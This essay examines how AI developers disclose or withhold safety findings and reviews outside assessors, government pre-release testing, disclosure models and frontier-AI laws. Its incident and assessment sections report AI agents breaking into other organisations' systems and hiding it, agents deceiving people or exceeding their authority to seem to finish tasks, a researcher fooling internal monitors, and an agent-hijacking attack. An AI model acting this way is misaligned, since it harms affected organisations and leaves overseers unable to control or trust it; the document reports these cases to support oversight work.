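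Some secrecy protects the public. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a published test result could show governments or criminals that a new kind of weapon was possible. People could also train a model on the test questions to make it more dangerous, or copy the methods that testers used to bring out a hidden ability. These are good reasons to keep methods from the public, but weaker reasons to withhold a finding from an assessor who can keep it confidential.

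Legal liability can discourage disclosure or encourage it. A written warning may help someone sue the company later, which discourages staff from writing it down. But Smith notes that managers may also worry about lawsuits if they don't disclose bad news promptly.

Investors can have a similarly mixed effect. Managers often disclose bad news. The standard models assume that they care only about today's share price, which would give a company about to raise money the strongest motive to hide a bad result. Smith cites research finding that these models can't explain how often companies publish pessimistic forecasts, and suggests that some managers want a reputation for being forthcoming. An AI developer that expects to need regulators' and customers' trust for years may think the same way.

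A developer may also stay quiet in the hope that a rival will stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't easily see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each waits for another to stop. A developer in that position might hide how worried it is, because a rival that expected it to stop soon would have more reason to keep going.

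### Reasons to exaggerate

Developers can also gain by making a model sound more dangerous than it is. A developer that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists similar motives that economists have found in patent races, where a firm may announce progress to show its strength or to drive out risk-averse competitors. A developer might also stress a danger hoping that lawmakers will restrict its rivals.

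Exaggeration can backfire. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) describe how the Soviet Union tried in the 1950s to persuade the United States that it was far ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own instead of giving up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

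Developers have reasons to overstate risks as well as understate them, so an alarming statement may not be an admission against interest. A warning is more believable when it goes against the developer's interests. OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of a real problem than a press release about a powerful model going on sale next week.

### When sharing could make matters worse

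Honest sharing could be dangerous if rivals learn from it how close the race is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that harms every team equally.

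A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. A high µ means skill matters a lot compared with the advantage a team can get by cutting safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. With e = 1, the weaker team gains nothing if the leader wins, so it will cut its safety as far as it must to win, as long as some safety is left. To prevent this, the leader must lower its own safety to 0.3, because the weaker team could then overtake it only by cutting its own safety to zero. The leader then wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead were 1 or more, the leader could win with full safety.

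The overall chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. These figures follow from the paper's formulas for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Sharing raises the risk in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row. The danger comes from weak teams that cut safety because they fear they're behind when teams know only their own capability, and from teams that discover they're close when they know each other's. The left-hand column has little practical use because a frontier developer can't avoid knowing how good its own models are.

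Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model. In theirs, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the stronger performer wins only with some probability. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a small lead helps:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance after allowing for what they spend on safety. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65 per cent of the time if m is 6 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 50. In the plotted example, making capabilities public increased the risk of disaster only when m was above about 6. In less decisive races, it reduced the risk, because a state that knew it was far behind had little reason to cut safety.

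Shevlane and colleagues cited this work when they warned that a developer might see a rival's test results, realise it was falling behind and cut safety to catch up. They also worried that sharing results before a release could alert rivals to a coming product and make them rush their own. In the model, the first worry holds only for a developer that learns it is slightly behind, since one that learns it is far behind competes less. Real people may react differently, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe development.

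The argument against sharing is strongest when developers are closely matched, a small lead is worth a great deal, each would hate to lose, and cutting safety work saves a lot of time. Some of these conditions may hold in frontier AI. But several companies can sell good models at the same time, so a small lead doesn't necessarily win the whole market. Developers can also estimate each other's strength from models already on sale, so sharing results a few weeks before a launch may add little to what they know.

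These models also leave out the main benefit of sharing. In them, every team already knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety, so no team can learn from a rival that a training method is worse than it looked. In the earlier example, developers A and B would both have halted their releases if they had exchanged their findings.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested separating the two kinds of information. Developers would promptly tell each other about important faults in how their models behave, describing the training only in general terms unless a particular method was to blame. They would report dangerous abilities only when a model passed a high threshold, and would withhold the details until release. This would have let A and B exchange their warnings without revealing much about their next products. It works less well for abilities such as hacking, where a warning that a model is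 dangerous also reveals how capable it is.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. To judge whether it withheld something, one needs to know when the incident happened, when the company learned of it and when it told others. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told others |
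|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Later in July |
| OpenAI's agents enter other companies' systems | Summer | During a review over the following months | During the same review |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | In tests dating back to April | Unclear | 30 July |

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, which was running the test, worked out that its agents were probably responsible. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its agents' role in July, so it went public at most 11 days after finding out.

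OpenAI therefore discovered the breach about a week late, and these dates don't show that it concealed what it knew. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the agents tried to hide what they had done. A model that does this can delay a report even if everyone at the company is honest.

KJZZ adds that OpenAI had spent recent months reviewing its agents' activities and notifying organisations the agents had affected. If a notice arrives in October about something that happened in July, OpenAI may have been slow to disclose it, or may have found the evidence only the day before. To tell which, one would need to know when OpenAI found the evidence for each organisation and when it sent the notice.

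Anthropic's case has the longer gap. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company had traced the three breaches to misconfigured tests going back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest test and the announcement. The gap alone isn't evidence of concealment, because outsiders don't know when Anthropic's staff first realised what had happened. They therefore can't tell how much of that time the company spent finding the problem and how much it spent deciding what to say.

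Companies could remove much of this doubt by publishing all three dates for every incident. The date of discovery is the easiest to leave vague, because one engineer may notice something odd weeks before anyone calls it a breach. A useful report would give the dates of both the first suspicion and the confirmation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

What outsiders learn about such incidents depends partly on whether employees feel free to talk to them. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info with an external AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported the dismissals on 1 October. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

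Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on making sure advanced models could still be monitored. He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the three employees' open letter.

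Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied that it was punishing dissent. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also cited a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

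Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. The former employees challenged OpenAI to give specifics, and OpenAI replied that it generally keeps employment matters private. That may be fair to the people concerned, but outsiders can't check its explanation. METR declined to comment. It's also possible that the employees broke a rule and that OpenAI enforced it more strictly because they were close to outside investigators.

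Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. But OpenAI said in the same statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it signed agreements with four, including METR.

The effect on the remaining staff is harder to see. CNBC (2026) quoted Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is one side's account. But even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, employees could become more cautious because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. If they do, an assessor can infer less from hearing no complaints, just as it can infer less from the silence of a rival that shares only some of its findings.

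## Outside assessors who see several developers' evidence

A developer that would not show its logs to a rival may show them to an outsider who promises to keep them confidential. If several developers do this, the outsider can put together evidence that none of them could have collected alone and publish a combined judgement without revealing who supplied what.

In the earlier example, developers A and B each had one warning sign and put the chance of a flaw in their shared training method at 5.7 per cent. An assessor who saw both warnings would put it at 27 per cent. The assessor could give both companies that figure without showing A's logs to B or B's test results to A.

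Even from a single number, though, one developer can learn something about another's evidence. A knows that both developers started from odds of 1 to 99 and that its own finding multiplied those odds by 6. If the assessor announces odds of 36 to 99, A can work out that B's finding also had a ratio of 6. With four developers, A could work out only the product of the other three ratios, so it couldn't tell one strong warning from three weaker ones. An assessor can therefore protect the companies' secrets better when more companies take part, or when it states its conclusion in words.

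### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, the non-profit organisation that checked Anthropic's staff survey, has tried this with four developers. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and then combine the results into one public assessment of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, which covered the month from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure:

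1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
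4. METR wrote the public report and released it on 19 May. The companies saw a draft a week earlier but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

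To test what the agents were capable of, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

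The evidence about motive included incidents that the companies had reported privately to METR. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

To test how much opportunity an AI would have to misbehave, a METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one that did. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. The best AI models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard, so METR thought current models would find it very difficult to evade the monitors.

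METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard for the companies to find and shut down.

An assessor who sees four companies' incidents at once is more likely to learn about rare ones. Suppose each company sees a certain kind of misbehaviour about once every four months. In a one-month assessment, an outsider would have a 22 per cent chance of learning about it by studying one company and a 63 per cent chance by studying all four. METR said the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

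The conclusion was nine weeks old when METR published it, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. In July, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face breach. That is a long time not to know, although the case differs from the one METR assessed because OpenAI had started those agents itself.

METR deliberately didn't tie the exercise to any release. For risks from misaligned models, it argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Agents can do harm inside a company long before customers see them. The drawback is that a developer about to launch a model gets no verdict on it. At most, the developer can consult its private report from the last round, though the arrangement didn't require it to.

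METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On 23 October, METR's *Featured Research* page still listed only the first one.

### Leaving without a trace

Any company could withdraw from the exercise, for any reason, before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR had agreed not to reveal any withdrawals. Four companies finished the exercise, but readers therefore can't tell whether others started it.

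Suppose each developer has a 20 per cent chance of a serious hidden problem. Half of those with a problem withdraw once METR finds it, and a tenth of the others withdraw for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of staff. Then 12 per cent of the developers that stay have a serious problem, compared with 56 per cent of those that withdraw.

If METR announced every departure, readers would know which companies to worry about. When a company leaves silently, readers can't distinguish it from companies that were never invited, so a company with a bad result can hide among them. In Dye's model, developers with bad test scores similarly hid among those with no scores.

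This means the four companies that stayed may be safer than the industry as a whole. It doesn't undermine METR's conclusion about those four, since METR had seen their evidence. The right to leave also gave each company some leverage before the report was written, because METR had a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

METR's website lists Amazon, as well as the four, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. That may refer to separate work, and it is not evidence that Amazon withdrew from this exercise. But outsiders can't tell from the public report whether it did. METR could remove most of this doubt next time by publishing how many companies began, without naming them.

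If the four companies had not been able to withdraw silently, some might have refused to take part, and readers would then have learned even less. Which rule is best depends on how many companies each would attract, which nobody outside the negotiations knows.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this in the public report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note.

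METR said it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices matter little for judging whether internal agents in general were dangerous in early 2026, but they make it much harder for a customer or regulator to tell which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

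METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Taking no payment removes one motive for leniency, but METR could still be lenient to protect its relationship with a company. A reader commented under METR's summary that the assessor needs that relationship more than the company does.

### Government tests before release

Governments can pay for their own testers, but they have mostly relied on developers to let them in. In 2024, the American and British AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they shared their findings with OpenAI before the launch and published a summary 13 days after it. (NIST is the US standards agency that housed the American institute.)

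The institutes ran separate tests of hacking, biology and software development, and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The American institute got help from specialists at agencies including the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, help that few private assessors could have arranged.

The two teams got opposite results on hacking. On 40 public exercises, the American team found that o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. The British team used 47 exercises, most of them private. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 per cent and the best earlier model 46 per cent. Either set of results alone would have made the question look more settled than it was. Some of the difference between the teams' results may be noise, since o1 solved only four more exercises than the earlier model in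 the American tests.

The public saw less than the two governments did because the British institute didn't publish its biology findings, so the public summary on biology relied on the American tests alone. The version of o1 that both teams tested had trouble using software tools. The teams worked around this but warned that a better-adapted version might score higher on many tests. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

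The summary contains no recommendation for or against release. OpenAI was free to decide what to do with the findings.

Both institutes have since changed their names, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. In its answers to a safety questionnaire, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidate. Access to the final candidate matters because results for an early version may not apply to the model that customers get.

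Government testers have also found faults that OpenAI's staff had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought no attacker could exploit. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product but ran the attack tests on the released version, so its findings led to repairs but could not have delayed the launch.

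OpenAI called these agreements voluntary, and the arrangement in the American presidential order of June 2026 is also voluntary, at least on paper. A bad result can still delay a launch, for example through the developer's own rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outside tests supplement the ones the company runs under its Preparedness Framework. A government finding could therefore persuade its Safety Advisory Group that a model had crossed a threshold, though the chief executive would still make the decision.

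The second is informal pressure. If the American system amounts to licensing, as Conner argued, a developer may not dare to launch a model against the government's wishes. The government hasn't published its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell which test results would lead it to object, or whether a developer could safely ignore the objection.

### Assessors inside the companies

Government testers have usually had access to a model for a few weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside assessors "permanent, employee-level access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These assessors, called embedded evaluators, remain employees of their own organisation but work inside the developer, with continuing access to its models, documents and people.

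Six days later, on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what its signatories thought would make such work credible:

1. **Independence.** No frontier developer should own or govern the assessor, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The assessor should have full editorial control.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
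3. **Openness.** Assessors should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only specific interests, such as privacy and security.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An assessor that reaches unflattering conclusions shouldn't have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
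5. **Access.** Assessors should see what senior staff doing similar risk work can see, and be able to talk to employees one to one.

More than 200 researchers eventually signed. Several signed as individuals but worked for organisations that could expect to do the assessing, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they had an interest in favourable terms. Most of the list also serves the public, since readers benefit when assessors can publish freely.

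The second condition would address a gap in how companies record dissent. If three assessors thought a model was safe and one didn't, a public report that gave only the majority view would leave out the dissent, which is the most useful information.

### The dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported from two people familiar with the talks that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. Amodei had publicly said that outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly endorsed "editorial independence", but the sources said that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have progressed.

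The companies feared that an assessor would carry trade secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, because the information that shows how dangerous a model is may also show how to build it. The companies discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

That second restriction would protect secrets but lose the benefits of pooling. The assessor in the opening example could connect A's warning with B's only because it saw both. If each assessor works at a single company, two assessors could each see half of the evidence for a shared fault, and neither would have reason to raise the alarm.

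Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said assessors it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new assessors. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

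These replies don't contradict the sources outright. Anthropic objected to a description of all its talks, and its reply was about current conversations, which may have changed since 5 October. It also confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some assessors. Reuters separately saw a contract that barred an assessor from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent.

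METR and Redwood Research had already experienced the problem when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after reading the company's comments. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that they hadn't wanted to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

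In 2026, developers chose their own assessors, and few rules required them to use one. An assessor chosen this way has to consider whether an honest report might reduce its chance of being chosen again. The more developers compete for reputable assessors, the smaller this risk is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

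Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as freely as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, but Anthropic selected METR, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

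Other assessors get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the assessor can object |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only assessor in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. That gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic while judging its work. Anthropic was also planning to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting group Accenture.

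OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower and divide the work by subject. ITPro reported that METR would carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it found.

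The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, published its terms in the most detail, and thezvi reproduced them. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers;
- demanding tests don't provoke subversion;
- the models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

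Small doubts about each of the four claims could add up to a large one. It helps that one team will examine all four claims, because that team can say how confident it is in the whole argument.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

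A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from conversations with staff. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers learn more from this than if Apollo said nothing, but not much, because they don't know what OpenAI refused to confirm.

Critics thought the agreements gave assessors much less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system staff use for work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they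 have a substantive conversation.

The approved list of employees is a serious weakness for anyone looking for private evidence, because the person who noticed an odd gap in a log may not be on it. That person may also not want a manager to know about the conversation, particularly after OpenAI dismissed the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

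METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it is the obvious organisation to notice a fault shared by the two companies' models. To do so, its two teams would need to compare their findings, and the accounts by Reuters and ITPro don't make clear whether they can. A confidentiality clause that prevented this would remove most of the benefit of having one organisation work with both companies.

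### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned a permanent body to set common rules. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. He wanted the US government to back it, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026).

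The White House drafted an order to create a joint body, but according to 李 the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

The comparison with FINRA is weak without government involvement. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. A developer that disliked the Standards Authority's verdict could presumably leave, unless its contracts or a new law prevented it.

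The organisers expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The authority could cover these developers later if their models became capable enough. It would also set the criteria for which models need assessment, so its founders could influence which of their competitors have to pay for it.

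The working group was divided over testing too. Some members thought the authority should add its own tests because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to examine increasingly complex models. Others had not decided how the two bodies would share the work. The candidates for scientific adviser included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. If she took the post, METR would be assessing companies that had helped to found the authority she advised.

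Reports differ on how far the plan had got. In mid-September, the news site CNA described the three companies as considering a self-regulatory body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were pushing ahead and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. ETV Bharat reported that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to run it, whereas 李 listed him among several candidates, some of whom nobody had formally contacted. As of 4 December, no reliable report showed that the authority had launched, and even its name was provisional.

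### The White House Accord

The same three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and does not specify how the evaluations should work.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to fix some dates. Reuters relayed the White House's statement, which lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, among the participants:

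| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. As Reuters reported it, the statement doesn't define independence or say whether the auditor will publish anything. The companies have four weeks from the meeting to hire an auditor, which favours firms they already know. OpenAI had linked its November agreements to the accord, so it may argue that it has met part of the first deadline. But an assessor that studies four claims for four months does a different job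 from an auditor who monitors controls all year.

The same statement repeated the government's view that the encryption weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic had found "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This adds some support to the companies' own assurance, because officials could question the companies about evidence that outsiders couldn't see. The support would be stronger if the government had published its assessment separately instead of in a statement about a meeting with the companies.

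### Access, independence and power

The arrangements differ most in how much an assessor can see and what it can then say.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information at four companies | METR takes no payment, but companies can leave | Its own conclusions, after redactions | None |
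| US and UK institutes | Models shortly before release, if developers provide them | Government staff | Their own findings, though some stay secret | None under the voluntary agreements; unclear in current US practice |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to a risk assessor's on the staff | Anthropic chose METR | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI chose Apollo | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | None |
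| Standards Authority | Undecided | The companies it would oversee are founding it | Undecided | Unspecified |
| Accord auditors | The company's safety controls | Each company hires its own | No stated duty | None |

METR's report gives the widest current view, covering four companies, but it let each of them drop out or redact material. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the deepest view, but of only one company. A second industry-wide report that drew on embedded staff at several developers would combine the two, but every company involved would have to let METR use what it had learned inside.

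None of the private assessors can hold back a release, and their timetables make it hard even to influence one. Apollo's four months could run until mid-March 2027 if its team started when OpenAI announced the agreement. If OpenAI released a model in January, the public might learn of a fault from Apollo's reports only after customers had been exposed to it for weeks.

An assessor that finds an urgent problem before a launch needs to quickly reach someone who can stop the launch. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories wanted assessors to have prompt, unfiltered access to boards and other oversight bodies. That access may matter more to a release decision than the right to publish, because a director can act on a private warning the same day.

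## Making honest reports pay

Even an assessor who works inside a company depends on what its staff have tested and written down, and on what they feel free to discuss. Lawmakers and researchers have come up with several measures, addressing different failures, to give developers more reason to report honestly than to stay silent or shade the truth.

| Device | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Required tests | Not testing |
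| Registering tests in advance | Hiding bad results |
| Penalties for false statements, and outside audits | Misstating results |
| Whistleblower protection | Silencing staff |
| Scoring rules and peer prediction | Misstating beliefs |
| Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs | Misstating results |
| Confidential reporting | Hiding incidents and near misses |

### Removing doubt about whether results exist

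In Dye's model, a developer with a bad score can stay silent because outsiders don't know whether it ran a test. If every developer has to run the same test, outsiders know that each one has a score, and they can again assume the worst of any that doesn't publish it.

The penalty for not testing has to be large enough to make testing more profitable. In the earlier example, a developer made 82 million dollars on average by releasing a model untested and 70 million by testing it first. A fine of more than 12 million would be enough if the authorities always caught offenders. If they caught one in five, the fine would have to exceed 60 million.

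Registration addresses selective reporting. Before running any tests, the developer files a plan that names the model version, the tests, the number of attempts, the time and computing power available to the testers, and the score that would count as a warning. It must then report on every item. If a developer published only the best of five results, the registered plan would show that four were missing. To keep the questions secret, the developer could publish only a hash of the plan and show the plan to an assessor later. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

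Medical researchers have had to register many clinical trials since the 2000s. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit in the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

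Registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly run a trial with thousands of patients, but an AI developer can try a test overnight and register it only if the model passes. To catch this, an assessor would need to see records of what the developer's computers had run.

### What the law demands

California's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments,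 the results, and the extent to which outside assessors were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws built on the same "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which sets out in detail what developers of the most capable models should report.

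| Law | Main duty | Does it apply before release? | Maximum penalty for false statements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish summaries of risk assessments | Before or at release | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Before or at release | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Summaries before or at release; audits on a yearly cycle | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
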